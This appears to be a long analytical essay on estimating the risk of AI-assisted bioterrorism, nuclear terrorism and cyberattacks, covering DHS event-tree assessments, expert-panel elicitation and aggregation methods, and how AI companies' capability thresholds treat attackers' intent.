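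In *Atomic Obsession* (2009), Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, listed 20 obstacles that terrorists would have to overcome to build a nuclear bomb and get it to a target. Among other things, they would have to obtain enough material, avoid being cheated or betrayed, recruit skilled people, build the bomb in secret, and move it to the target without being discovered. If they had an even chance of overcoming each obstacle, one attempt would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of success. If they had a one-in-three chance at each, the chance of success would be about one in 3.5 billion.

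Bunn's figure covers all attempts in a decade, while Mueller's covers a single attempt. The table makes them comparable by assuming one attempt a year and 20 obstacles.

| Chance of passing each obstacle | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of an attack in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 350 million |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 105,000 |
| 75% | 0.32% | 3.1% |
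| 84.4% | 3.4% | 29% |

Raising the assumed chance that terrorists overcome each obstacle from 50% to 84.4% increases the estimated risk by a factor of about 30,000. Few experts could say with confidence which percentage is closer to the truth for an obstacle such as moving a bomb across a border undetected.

Mueller's even odds are probably too low for the later obstacles, because only an unusually competent group would get that far. Bunn uses only a few broad stages, so he may miss difficulties that a longer list would reveal. A bomb designer could improve both estimates of whether a group could build a weapon. Bunn knows a great deal about how well countries guard their nuclear material, which affects the chance of theft. Terrorism scholars and intelligence analysts are better placed to estimate how many groups seek a bomb and how often they try.

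Bunn's estimate of 29% almost matches the survey's average of 29.2%, but Booker and colleagues list his article among those that cite the survey, so the agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The twenty years since 2006 can't settle the dispute with Mueller, because a risk of 3.4% a year leaves a 50% chance of no attack in twenty years.

Another kind of model doesn't break an attack into steps. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that deaths from terrorism follow a power law, with attacks that kill at least ten times as many people being about a third as frequent. They assumed one biological attack a year and extrapolated to attacks that could cause human extinction, to make a rough guess at the order of magnitude of the risk.

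For attacks that kill more than 100,000 people, their assumptions give an annual risk of 0.32%, almost the same as the 0.3% median from the survey by Williams and colleagues. But the rate of one incident a year includes hoaxes and attacks that hurt nobody, while the power law describes attacks that kill at least one person. With a rate of one fatal incident in 43 years, the annual risk falls to 0.007%. This method doesn't require estimates of how hard the biology is or how many people would try, but it assumes that whatever produced small attacks in the past will also produce very large ones.

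### The Homeland Security event tree

DHS had the most elaborate of these models. A 2004 presidential directive on biodefence required regular assessments of biological threats, and the department completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk to help officials decide which vaccines, drugs and detectors to pay for.

The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way and gives each branch a probability. In simplified form, it worked as follows:

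1. Analysts estimated how often each type of terrorist group would start a biological attack.
2. They gave probabilities to the group's choices of target, agent and method of release.
3. Further branches covered getting the agent, producing it and transporting it.
4. At several points, the authorities might discover and stop the attack.
5. For attacks that went ahead, computer models estimated how many people would be exposed, fall ill and die, allowing for medical treatment.
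6. Multiplying the probabilities along each path by its consequences, and adding up the paths for each agent, gave that agent's risk.

Intelligence analysts judged what terrorists would try and which agents and targets they would choose. Technical specialists supplied the values for production, release and the course of disease. Suppose the analysts expect 0.1 attempts a year and think 30% would use a particular agent, while the specialists think 20% of the groups attempting this could produce it. If half of the remaining attempts escape discovery, the expected number of releases is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.003 a year. If each release would kill 5,000 people, the agent's risk is 15 expected deaths a year.

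DHS was building laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland that could improve the technical half of this calculation, but no experiment there could check the 0.1 or the 30%. CISSM's *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019) describes the laboratories' mission as including the study of vulnerabilities and consequences.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked a National Research Council committee to review its method for assessing bioterrorism risk. The committee's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults.

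The committee objected above all to treating terrorists' choices as chance events with fixed probabilities. Suppose experts think that terrorists would choose agent X 70% of the time and agent Y 30% of the time, and that an attack would kill 10,000 people with X or 8,000 with Y. The expected toll of an attack is 9,400. If a new drug cuts deaths from X to 1,000, the tree gives an expected toll of 3,100, a fall of two thirds. But terrorists who know about the drug may switch to Y, which would make the toll 8,000, a fall of only 15%. The committee wanted DHS to explore models in which attackers pursue their own aims and respond to defences, so that the models calculate attackers' choices instead of taking them as inputs.

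It also thought the assessment was more complicated than the evidence justified. DHS had asked experts for a range of possible values for each probability, with a weight on each value. When the probabilities are independent, the expected risk depends only on their averages, so the extra detail makes the assessment look more precise without changing the expected risk. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the calculations from the documentation.

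DHS then normalised the results, presenting each agent's risk as a share of the total. An agent with a 40% share might account for four expected deaths a year or 4,000. Officials could use the shares to divide a fixed budget between agents, but not to decide how large the budget should be. They could also learn little about new or engineered agents from a list of known ones.

The department kept the event tree. The 2010 article that Brown and Cox criticised was partly a response to this review. In it, Ezell, Steven Bennett of DHS and their co-authors argued that event trees were still useful and that analysts could combine them with other methods, including models of attackers' decisions. DHS updated the assessment, extended the approach to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, combined the results, and supported research on attackers who adapt.

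Even after these changes, the Academies' 2010 review of the whole department found that its methods of risk analysis, except those for natural disasters, were not yet adequate to support decisions because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable.

### Whether such models can be tested

In *Rare Events* (2009), JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, examined whether models drawing on the social sciences could anticipate extreme terrorist attacks, including those with weapons of mass destruction. It concluded that nobody can validate a model that predicts a kind of event that has never happened, and that governments can't rely on unvalidated models. It recommended working on smaller, well-defined parts of the problem that researchers can test.

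A model of a nuclear attack fails JASON's test, but some of its parts might pass. For example, inspectors can try to smuggle harmless radioactive material past border detectors and count how often they succeed. An estimate of how often terrorists make an attempt would be much harder to test.

JASON's standard is right for anyone who claims to predict an attack, but it is too strict to apply to every use of a model. A government deciding whether to guard a uranium store has to act on some belief about the risk, and leaving that belief unwritten doesn't make it more accurate. A model can also show that one measure is better than another across all plausible inputs. For instance, if better locks halve the chance of theft, they halve the risk from that route whether it began at 3% or 0.003%, although the absolute reduction depends on which figure was right.

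A later National Academies report requested by Congress, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), reviewed the available methods without calculating a risk of its own. The committee found that all of them suffer from sparse evidence and depend on judgments about how people will behave, so analysts need to state their assumptions and uncertainties openly. It still considered risk analysis useful for organising what is known and comparing possible policies. Righetti draws similar advice from the wider literature, recommending that analysts keep the model simple, describe the threat in words as well as numbers, and consult experts with a representative range of views.

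## Choosing a panel, questioning it and combining its answers

Few recent panels on AI misuse have included a representative range of experts. Organisers have mostly recruited biologists, security specialists and superforecasters, and asked them about attackers as well as technology.

### Who sat on the recent panels

The largest panel produced the 0.3% and 1.5% estimates of epidemic risk. Williams and colleagues surveyed its 46 experts for the Forecasting Research Institute, recruiting them from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering-biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. About 46% had studied a branch of biology and 26% medicine. That leaves about 13 people from other fields, and the institute's description of the participants doesn't mention terrorism scholars.

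The survey's 22 superforecasters gave answers similar to the experts'. This agreement only weakly confirms the experts' answers, because superforecasters rely on evidence from specialists, and neither group had an obvious source of evidence about attackers.

The respondents nevertheless estimated how many people would try. Righetti reports that their answers for biology PhDs ranged from roughly 1 to 100 serious attempts per million PhDs a year. For the 150,000 PhDs in the GovAI model, that would mean 0.15 to 15 attempts a year. The top of that range is more attempts in one year than all 13 known cases from 1993 to 2024 of anyone pursuing a biological agent other than a toxin. A terrorism scholar could have pointed this out while the survey was still open.

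The median expert in the survey put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also strengthened their safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This drop, the survey's most encouraging result, also depends on beliefs about attackers, such as whether a plotter whose order was refused would give up or try another supplier.

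The institute had met a similar difficulty in a 2022 forecasting tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of them specialists in biological risk. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that participants disagreed about whether a base rate for biological attacks should include attempts. Most counted only attacks large enough to settle the question they were forecasting, which gave a base rate of zero for most questions about deliberate use. They also argued about motive, and many doubted that anyone would choose a weapon they couldn't aim. Terrorism scholars could have tested that argument against records of abandoned plots.

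The nonprofit SaferAI asked about attackers more systematically. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model has separate entries for the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success, and the damage. For one model, of ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these entries would change as AI improved.

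The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. Murray and colleagues point out that probabilities, unlike quantities, can't exceed 100%, which may explain some of the difference. When they had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, play five cybersecurity experts, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and nobody knows which were closer to the truth.

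Cybersecurity experts are better qualified than virologists to judge attackers, because their field routinely tracks criminal groups and ransomware attacks are common enough to be counted. But the number of groups active today doesn't show how many more people would turn to cybercrime if AI made it easier. A cybersecurity panel would therefore benefit from including a criminologist who has interviewed offenders.

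### When experts forecast a laboratory trial

Panels seldom learn whether their answers were right. Active Site's laboratory trial of novices was an exception, because Parry and colleagues collected forecasts before the results were known. The table compares the median forecasts with the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
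| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Of the 15 most accurate forecasters, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts, and none were virologists. Because the groups were small, luck may explain part of the difference. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups stayed in the same order more than 75% of the time, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

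The superforecasters were better at predicting how many novices would succeed, but it is less clear that they were better at predicting uplift. Their medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' medians imply an increase of a third. The trial found a slight fall, but its margin of error included both increases. Dividing one median by another doesn't necessarily give a typical forecaster's estimate of uplift, but using the superforecasters' uplift estimate instead of the virologists' would have done little to improve a risk model that multiplies a baseline by an uplift.

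The virologists' poor result shows why an expert's subject shouldn't be defined too broadly. Virologists know which steps are difficult for trained people, but few have watched a beginner work for eight weeks without a supervisor. Someone who teaches introductory laboratory courses might have predicted the outcome better than a distinguished virologist.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a major human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Their median estimate was that a fivefold uplift would roughly double outbreak risk, but this doesn't show why they expected risk to rise less than uplift. They may have thought that novices were a small part of the threat, would fail at a later stage or would rarely try.

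The range of estimates narrowed after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers. The evidence may have persuaded them, or they may have moved towards the group. A second survey showing them only the trial's results could have separated the two effects.

### Recruiting by factor

An organiser can avoid most of these problems by listing the factors in the estimate before inviting anyone, then finding at least three or four people whose work bears on each factor. For a model like GovAI's, that would mean people who have trained novices, people who test suppliers' screening, epidemiologists, scholars who have coded or investigated actual plots, and, if possible, intelligence analysts. "Biosecurity expert" is too broad a category because it covers both people who study vaccines and people who study Aum Shinrikyo.

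The organiser should also look for people who disagree. Righetti chose experts with different published views, and had the Forecasting Research Institute recommend superforecasters based on the quality of their earlier answers. Righetti didn't know those superforecasters' opinions, so couldn't favour the ones who agreed with the model.

Volunteers may still differ from the people who decline. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts to recruit its nine. The 2022 tournament recruited partly through organisations concerned with human extinction, and Williams warns that the tournament's biological specialists are unlikely to be representative of their field. Organisers can publish how many people they invited from each field and how many accepted.

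Dividing the questions by subject also saves each expert a lot of work. SaferAI's ransomware model had ten factors at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason, and then revise them. If six factors were technical and four concerned attackers, a technical expert would give only 30 estimates and a criminologist only 20. They could use the time saved to check their evidence.

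### Asking each group about its own subject first

The whole panel has to agree on what it is estimating before anyone gives a number. *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (Smith, Barons and Leonelli, 2015) covers how to combine the judgments of separate expert panels, using nuclear emergencies and food poverty as examples. In its scheme, everyone first agrees on the policies to compare, the kinds of outcome that matter, the variables in the model, and how those variables depend on one another. Each panel can then work on its own part. Without that agreement, one group might estimate attempts by trained biologists while the other estimates attempts by anyone with a computer.

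The procedure below puts each group's own subject first:

1. Each person privately estimates the factors in their own field and writes down the evidence behind each number.
2. People from the same field compare answers and revise them privately.
3. The groups exchange estimates and reasons, and question each other.
4. Everyone answers the joint questions, which concern factors that depend on both skill and motive.
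5. Everyone privately revises their estimates, and the facilitator combines them.
6. The facilitator records who still disagrees, about which factor, and why.

The 2022 tournament used a similar order. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters and experts first discussed their forecasts within their own groups. The organisers then merged the groups for a second round of debate and revision. On a misuse panel, this order would let three terrorism scholars work out their own view of what terrorists want before hearing the views of ten biologists.

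Questions that both groups help answer need a stated condition. If the facilitator asks "How many people would try if AI made it easier?", each panelist may imagine a different AI. The facilitator could instead ask the terrorism scholars how many of a million science graduates would start an attempt if they believed they had a 1% chance of succeeding within a year, and then how many would if they believed the chance was 10%. The technical experts would estimate the real chance in each case, and what a graduate who had used the AI for a week would probably believe the chance to be. If the scholars answered 0.03 and 0.06 per million, their reasons for the doubling would be on record, unlike the doubling in Righetti's AI scenario, which rests on one person's judgment.

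Very small probabilities are hard to picture, so Righetti gave reviewers a list for comparison. The list included the annual chance of being struck by lightning, at one in a million, and the chance that a random American is a neurosurgeon, at one in 60,000. A scholar who has never estimated attempts per million people can at least consider whether would-be epidemic terrorists are rarer than people struck by lightning.

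Facilitators should expect some people to misread the questions. In SaferAI's ransomware study, one expert gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Some respondents to the epidemic survey cited Covid-19 as proof that a known virus could cause a new pandemic, although many people are now immune to it. The facilitator should restate each surprising answer in plain words ("you expect 15 attempts a year by biology PhDs") and ask whether the expert meant it.

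### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

The classic procedure for sharing reasons and revising answers is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Panellists answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually over two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and panellists can correct simple mistakes after reading others' reasons. But they can't easily question one another, and some organisers keep running rounds until the answers converge, which rewards people for giving in. The method also doesn't guarantee agreement. Answers on Boddie and colleagues' panel ranged from 1% to 100%.

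SaferAI used a variant called the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. The experts then discuss their answers in a facilitated meeting to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. Each then privately gives a final estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically.

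In an earlier pilot, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the protocol to estimate how likely a criminal group was to create working malicious software with help from AI. They split the experts into two groups, because people in groups of more than five tend not to use everyone's opinion, and they separated colleagues from the same organisation. For each level of AI ability, the experts had seven and a half minutes to make an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

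Seven experts answered every question, but Murray and colleagues excluded two people's responses after learning that those two had misunderstood what they were estimating. A short meeting can work for one well-defined technical step, but it would be a poor way to estimate an attempt rate, because a terrorism scholar needs time to go back to the case files.

IDEA is the better choice for a mixed panel, mainly because it includes live discussion. A virologist can ask a scholar what "abandoned" means in a database and get an answer in a minute, while a Delphi panel might need another round to discover that the two were using the word differently. Live discussion does reduce anonymity, and a confident speaker may sway people who know more. Keeping final estimates private and asking the relevant specialists to speak first both reduce that danger.

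The last step, recording dissent, is easy to neglect. A useful record includes the dissenter's field, the factor in dispute, the number they would use and the evidence that would change their mind. If the only panel member who had studied attackers gave a lower attempt rate, a report that attributed it to "one member" would leave out the dissenter's expertise, as the public assessment of Iraq's aluminium tubes did.

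### Weighting experts by test questions

Most panels give every member's answer equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative in which experts first answer test questions whose answers the facilitator knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall below the low value on 5% of the questions, between the low and middle values on 45%, between the middle and high values on 45%, and above the high value on 5%.

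Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. With N questions, it is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where the pᵢ are the expected shares (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) and the sᵢ are the shares the expert achieved. Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For one of them, the true answers fall into the four ranges 1, 4, 5 and 0 times, and the score is 0.68. The other gives ranges that are too narrow, so the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, and the score is 0.0018. Cooke then multiplies each score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can win by always answering "between zero and a billion". Here the overconfident expert would have almost no influence, however distinguished their career.

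A misuse panel needs separate test questions for each field. Technical experts could forecast how many novices in an unpublished trial completed each step, or what share of test orders suppliers refused. Terrorism scholars could forecast how many of the next 50 plots added to a database involved a toxin, or how many of the plotters had told someone about their plans. Each expert would then have one weight for technical factors and another for factors about attackers, because a single weight would give a virologist who did well on laboratory questions more say about motives.

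Parry and colleagues ranked forecasters by their accuracy on 12 questions that the trial had settled. The 15 most accurate put the annual outbreak risk at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample. Their accuracy is a reason to trust them more about novices, but a much weaker reason to trust them more about terrorists. The outbreak estimate also depends on how many people would attack and how many accidents would happen, which the 12 questions did not test.

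Test questions can show whether a terrorism scholar knows how often ordinary plots fail, but not whether the scholar can distinguish one attempt per million people from one per hundred million. With only ten questions, a couple of unlucky answers can also ruin a good expert's score. A sensible compromise is to give less weight to experts whom the tests show to be clearly overconfident and to weight the rest equally.

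SaferAI tried an easier check, testing whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. An expert with a low correlation may be ignoring good reasons for doubt, but may also be the only person who knows the answer. On a panel with nine biologists and one terrorism scholar, this check would penalise the scholar for being confident about attackers when the biologists disagreed.

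### When one side has secret evidence

An intelligence analyst may know of plots that never became public, and a technical expert may have seen a confidential test. In the epidemic survey, the median expert thought only about 10% of science graduates could obtain genetic material that suppliers ought to refuse them. A large cluster of experts gave much higher figures, some citing private red-teaming studies. The other respondents couldn't tell whether these experts knew something important or had overrated a weak study.

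The facilitator can ask anyone with secret evidence for two estimates, one using only public evidence and one using everything they know. If an analyst's estimates are 0.01 and 0.05 attempts per million people, the others learn that the secret evidence raised the analyst's estimate fivefold, without learning what it was. They can then ask whether the evidence concerns one plot or many, whether the analyst has seen the raw reports, and whether anyone with the opposite view has examined them. Such questions might have exposed the weakness of Curveball's story about mobile laboratories.

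Several panellists may have seen the same secret study. If four experts each raise their estimates because of one red-team exercise, the facilitator should count it as one piece of evidence. A reviewer with access to the material can check for this and judge whether the multiplier is reasonable. The final report should give both the public estimate and the adjusted one, so that a reader who distrusts the secret evidence can see what difference it made.

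Technical experts sometimes have to withhold details that would help an attacker. For this reason, the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked about catastrophic and extinction risks from pathogens only in separate surveys, not in the tournament's discussions. That was prudent, but it meant nobody could challenge the reasoning behind the answers. Terrorism scholars rarely need such details. They usually need to know only how long a step takes, what it costs, how many people it needs, and whether neighbours or suppliers would notice.

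### Combining two groups' answers

In an example with invented numbers, a panel must estimate how many people with the skill to make a dangerous virus start a serious attempt each year. The technical experts think 50,000 people have the skill, and guess that one in a million of them would try in a given year. The terrorism scholars guess that 1,000,000 people have the skill, but that one in 100 million of them would try.

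| Estimate | People able | Attempts per million able people per year | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical experts | 50,000 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Terrorism scholars | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Geometric mean of the two | 224,000 | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| Each group on its own subject | 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and it suits estimates that differ by large factors. Here it gives √(0.05 × 0.01), or about 0.022 attempts a year, one every 45 years. Using the technical experts' answer about ability and the scholars' answer about attempts gives 0.0005, or one every 2,000 years. The second result is about 45 times lower, although both use the same four answers.

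The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 20 for ability and 100 for attempts, but only by a factor of five for the total, so a facilitator who had asked only for totals might have reported rough agreement. Each group gives the lower number in its own field, perhaps because specialists know the obstacles there and assume the other half of the problem is easy.

Splitting the estimate into factors doesn't help if everyone still has equal weight on every factor. The geometric mean of the ability estimates times the geometric mean of the attempt rates is again 0.022. The result changes only when each group gets more weight on its own subject. If that weight is w, and the other group's weight is 1 − w, then

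Attempts per year = 0.0005 × 2,000^(1 − w)

The factor of 2,000 is the product of the two disagreements, 20 × 100. Weighting the groups equally gives 0.022. Giving each group 75% of the weight on its own subject gives 0.0033, and giving it 90% gives 0.0011. Ordinary averages are more sensitive to large guesses. Averaging the two groups' totals gives 0.03, but averaging each factor and then multiplying gives 0.27, more than 500 times the result of using only each group's estimate on its own subject.

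Taking each group's answer only on its own subject is better when the groups have agreed on definitions, each has real evidence for its own factor, and their answers about the other factor are little more than guesses. The technical experts may have chosen one in a million simply because it sounded small, and averaging it with a rate based on 30 years of case files would make the estimate worse. The result of 0.0005 is what each group should have said if it had known the other's evidence, even though it is lower than either group's total.

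The method fails if a group's answer on its own subject depends on its guess about the other group's subject. Suppose the scholars know of one attempt by a skilled person in the past 100 years, and divided by their guess of 1,000,000 capable people to get a yearly rate of 0.01 attempts per million. If only 50,000 people were capable, the same case implies a rate of 0.2 per million. The correct total is then 0.01 attempts a year, as the scholars originally said. Multiplying their original rate by 50,000 people gives 0.0005, which is 20 times too low. The facilitator should therefore ask for the number of cases and the population behind every rate, and have the scholars redo the division once the technical experts have settled the population.

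Multiplying the factors also fails if they affect each other. If AI makes the work easier and raises the number of people able to do it to 500,000, multiplying that number by the scholars' old rate gives 0.005 attempts a year. That estimate leaves out anyone who is attracted because the work is easier. The panel needs the joint questions to count those people.

### Evidence that belongs to both groups

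Some evidence bears on both halves of an estimate, and two groups that use it separately can get the estimate wrong even if each reasons correctly. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) requires that panels be "separately informed" if they are to work alone. For misuse, the most obvious shared evidence is the absence of a successful attack.

Suppose there are either one or ten attempts a year, and each attempt has either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of success. A panel at first considers all four combinations equally likely, then learns that no attempt has succeeded in 80 years. That nearly rules out the combination of ten attempts a year and a 1% chance, which would have produced eight successes on average. But ten attempts a year still has a probability of about 25%, and so does a 1% chance of success.

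If the terrorism scholars report an updated average of 3.2 attempts a year, and the technical experts report an updated average chance of 0.32%, multiplying the two gives 0.0104 successes a year, but the correct answer is 0.0055. The product is too high because it ignores that the record almost rules out both values being high together. The panel can avoid this error if each group reports its view without using the shared evidence, and the facilitator then applies that evidence once, to the whole model.

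Smith and colleagues add that panels may contradict each other about a variable that affects each panel's part of the problem. In their food example, the price of oil affects both farming and transport, so the two panels should use the same forecast of it. On a misuse panel, the strength of AI safeguards is a similar shared variable. If the technical experts assume that companies block most dangerous requests and the terrorism scholars assume that plotters have an unrestricted model, the product of their estimates describes a situation that can't occur.

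They also describe an emergency system, built after the Chernobyl accident, that passed only average values from one module to the next and so lost the uncertainty in each. In the invented example, suppose the technical experts' 90% interval is 50,000 give or take a factor of three, and the scholars' is 0.01 per million give or take a factor of ten. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the 90% interval for attempts runs from about 0.00004 to 0.0064 a year, and the mean is about 0.0017, more than three times the middle estimate. The 0.022 from the geometric mean is above this whole interval, so the choice of method matters more here than the experts' stated uncertainty.

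SaferAI combines answers differently. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general approach, intended for biological as well as cyber risks, that uses a range for every factor and a computer simulation to combine them. In the ransomware model, each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, chosen at random. This keeps linked answers together, so it would avoid the error with the scholars' population, but it also keeps each expert's guesses about unfamiliar subjects. Applied to the two groups in the example, it would produce totals around 0.05 or 0.01 and never 0.0005. The method suits a panel whose members all know something about every factor, which is more plausible for ransomware than for epidemics.

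### Letting generalists put the parts together

Since no formula works in every case, someone has to judge which answers to combine and how. Superforecasters are good candidates because they are used to working with probabilities and have no field to defend. In the invented example, a superforecaster who asked how the scholars had reached 0.01 per million would discover the case count and correct the error.

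An expert's own estimates can also be inconsistent with each other. In the 2022 tournament, the biological specialists put the chance of human extinction from pathogens by 2100 at about 1%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.012%, more than 80 times lower. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for laboratory leaks and for attacks with biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates for specific events, or that the specialists had other routes to disaster in mind. An integrator could have asked them which explanation was correct.

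The argument against relying on superforecasters is that their record comes largely from short-term questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, though it notes that the groups disagreed substantially. Williams considers it unclear which group deserves more trust. That is the better reading, because no one's forecasts of such events have been tested yet. The superforecasters' success in forecasting Active Site's trial is encouraging, but they still overestimated the success rate of novices with AI by a factor of three.

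Generalists should therefore combine the specialists' evidence without replacing it. They would receive each group's estimates and reasons, along with the result of multiplying together the answers each group gave on its own subject. Each generalist would then privately give an overall estimate and explain any large departure from that result. Several of Righetti's reviewers similarly departed from their own calculated results, although the model remained a good approximation overall.

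Integrators who depart from the calculated result should give a reason that a specialist can check, such as that the scholars' rate already reflects how hard the work used to be, rather than just say that the result feels too low. If they can't explain the difference, the panel should publish both numbers and send the disputed factor back to the people who study it.

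## Deciding when an assessment may leave intent out

AI companies can rarely delay a model's release until a panel agrees on how many people would attempt an attack. The leading companies instead rely on capability thresholds, levels of AI performance at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. A threshold can be useful without an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, as long as every plausible estimate would lead to the same decision.

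### How company frameworks treat attackers

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. It crosses the second if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon at least as harmful as Covid-19. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and says it is concerned with teams that actual attackers could realistically assemble. Neither threshold depends on how many such people or teams want a weapon.

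Anthropic changed the second threshold in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company now thinks its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but the same models could have crossed the old threshold without any change in what attackers wanted.

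At the next step, which does involve likelihood, Anthropic recommends that the developer of a model past the first threshold make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The policy doesn't quantify "significantly" or specify whether the increase is relative or absolute. In Righetti's main AI scenario, if the attempt rate stays constant, the chance that a randomly chosen science graduate causes an epidemic in a given year rises elevenfold but remains below one in a billion. An assessor needs to know the attempt rate only to estimate the absolute increase.

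Anthropic does need an attempt rate for its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. These must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The August 2026 report divides the risk from new weapons into three steps, which the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out:

- Each threat actor has a 1% to 10% chance of making a well-resourced attempt.
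- Each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than Covid-19.
- A successful developer has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of releasing the weapon, usually on purpose.

The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Multiplying the three low values gives 1 in 200,000, and multiplying the three high values gives 1 in 500, which is consistent with the overall range if there are about ten such actors. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, with a factor of 10 coming from the chance of technical success and a factor of 40 from the two steps that depend mainly on people's decisions. thezvi thinks the estimates for both of those steps are too low, especially for large states, and asks how many actors Anthropic had in mind.

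The policy sets looser requirements for who checks such numbers. Anthropic requires external reviewers to have significant experience evaluating dangerous AI capabilities and behaviour. It lets reviewers divide the sections by expertise, but it doesn't require any of them to know about violent actors.

Heath's (2026) comparison in *Closing the Gap* found a similar emphasis on types of weapon at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework names terrorists as possible attackers in its section on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. But neither company's framework, nor Anthropic's, treats terrorism and violent extremism as a separate risk area.

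### The case for acting on capability alone

Companies have already acted without an estimate of the attempt rate. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites a 2026 report that found several companies had added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. One reason to do this is that intent is very hard to measure, even for a company that can read its users' conversations.

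An accident at Anthropic shows how hard this is. From May 2025 to April 2026, a mistaken setting switched off the company's biological-weapons filters for about 50,000 contractors, who generated 133 million exchanges with its models. As The Next Web reports, Anthropic later had a model search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

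Finding no attempts among 50,000 people is limited evidence that hardly anyone wants to make a weapon, because the true rate could still be as high as 60 per million, with 95% confidence. That upper limit is 2,000 times the 0.03 per million per year that Righetti assumed for science graduates. Contractors doing paid work are also unlikely to resemble people planning an attack.

Requests that look malicious are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven categories. According to the news outlet WDBO, unnamed actors sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons, and someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. Legitimate scientists study such questions too, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*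 warns that sophisticated attackers disguise their work as ordinary research. It also cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. That assessment is a good reason to believe that hostile actors exist, but it doesn't show how many would use a particular company's model.

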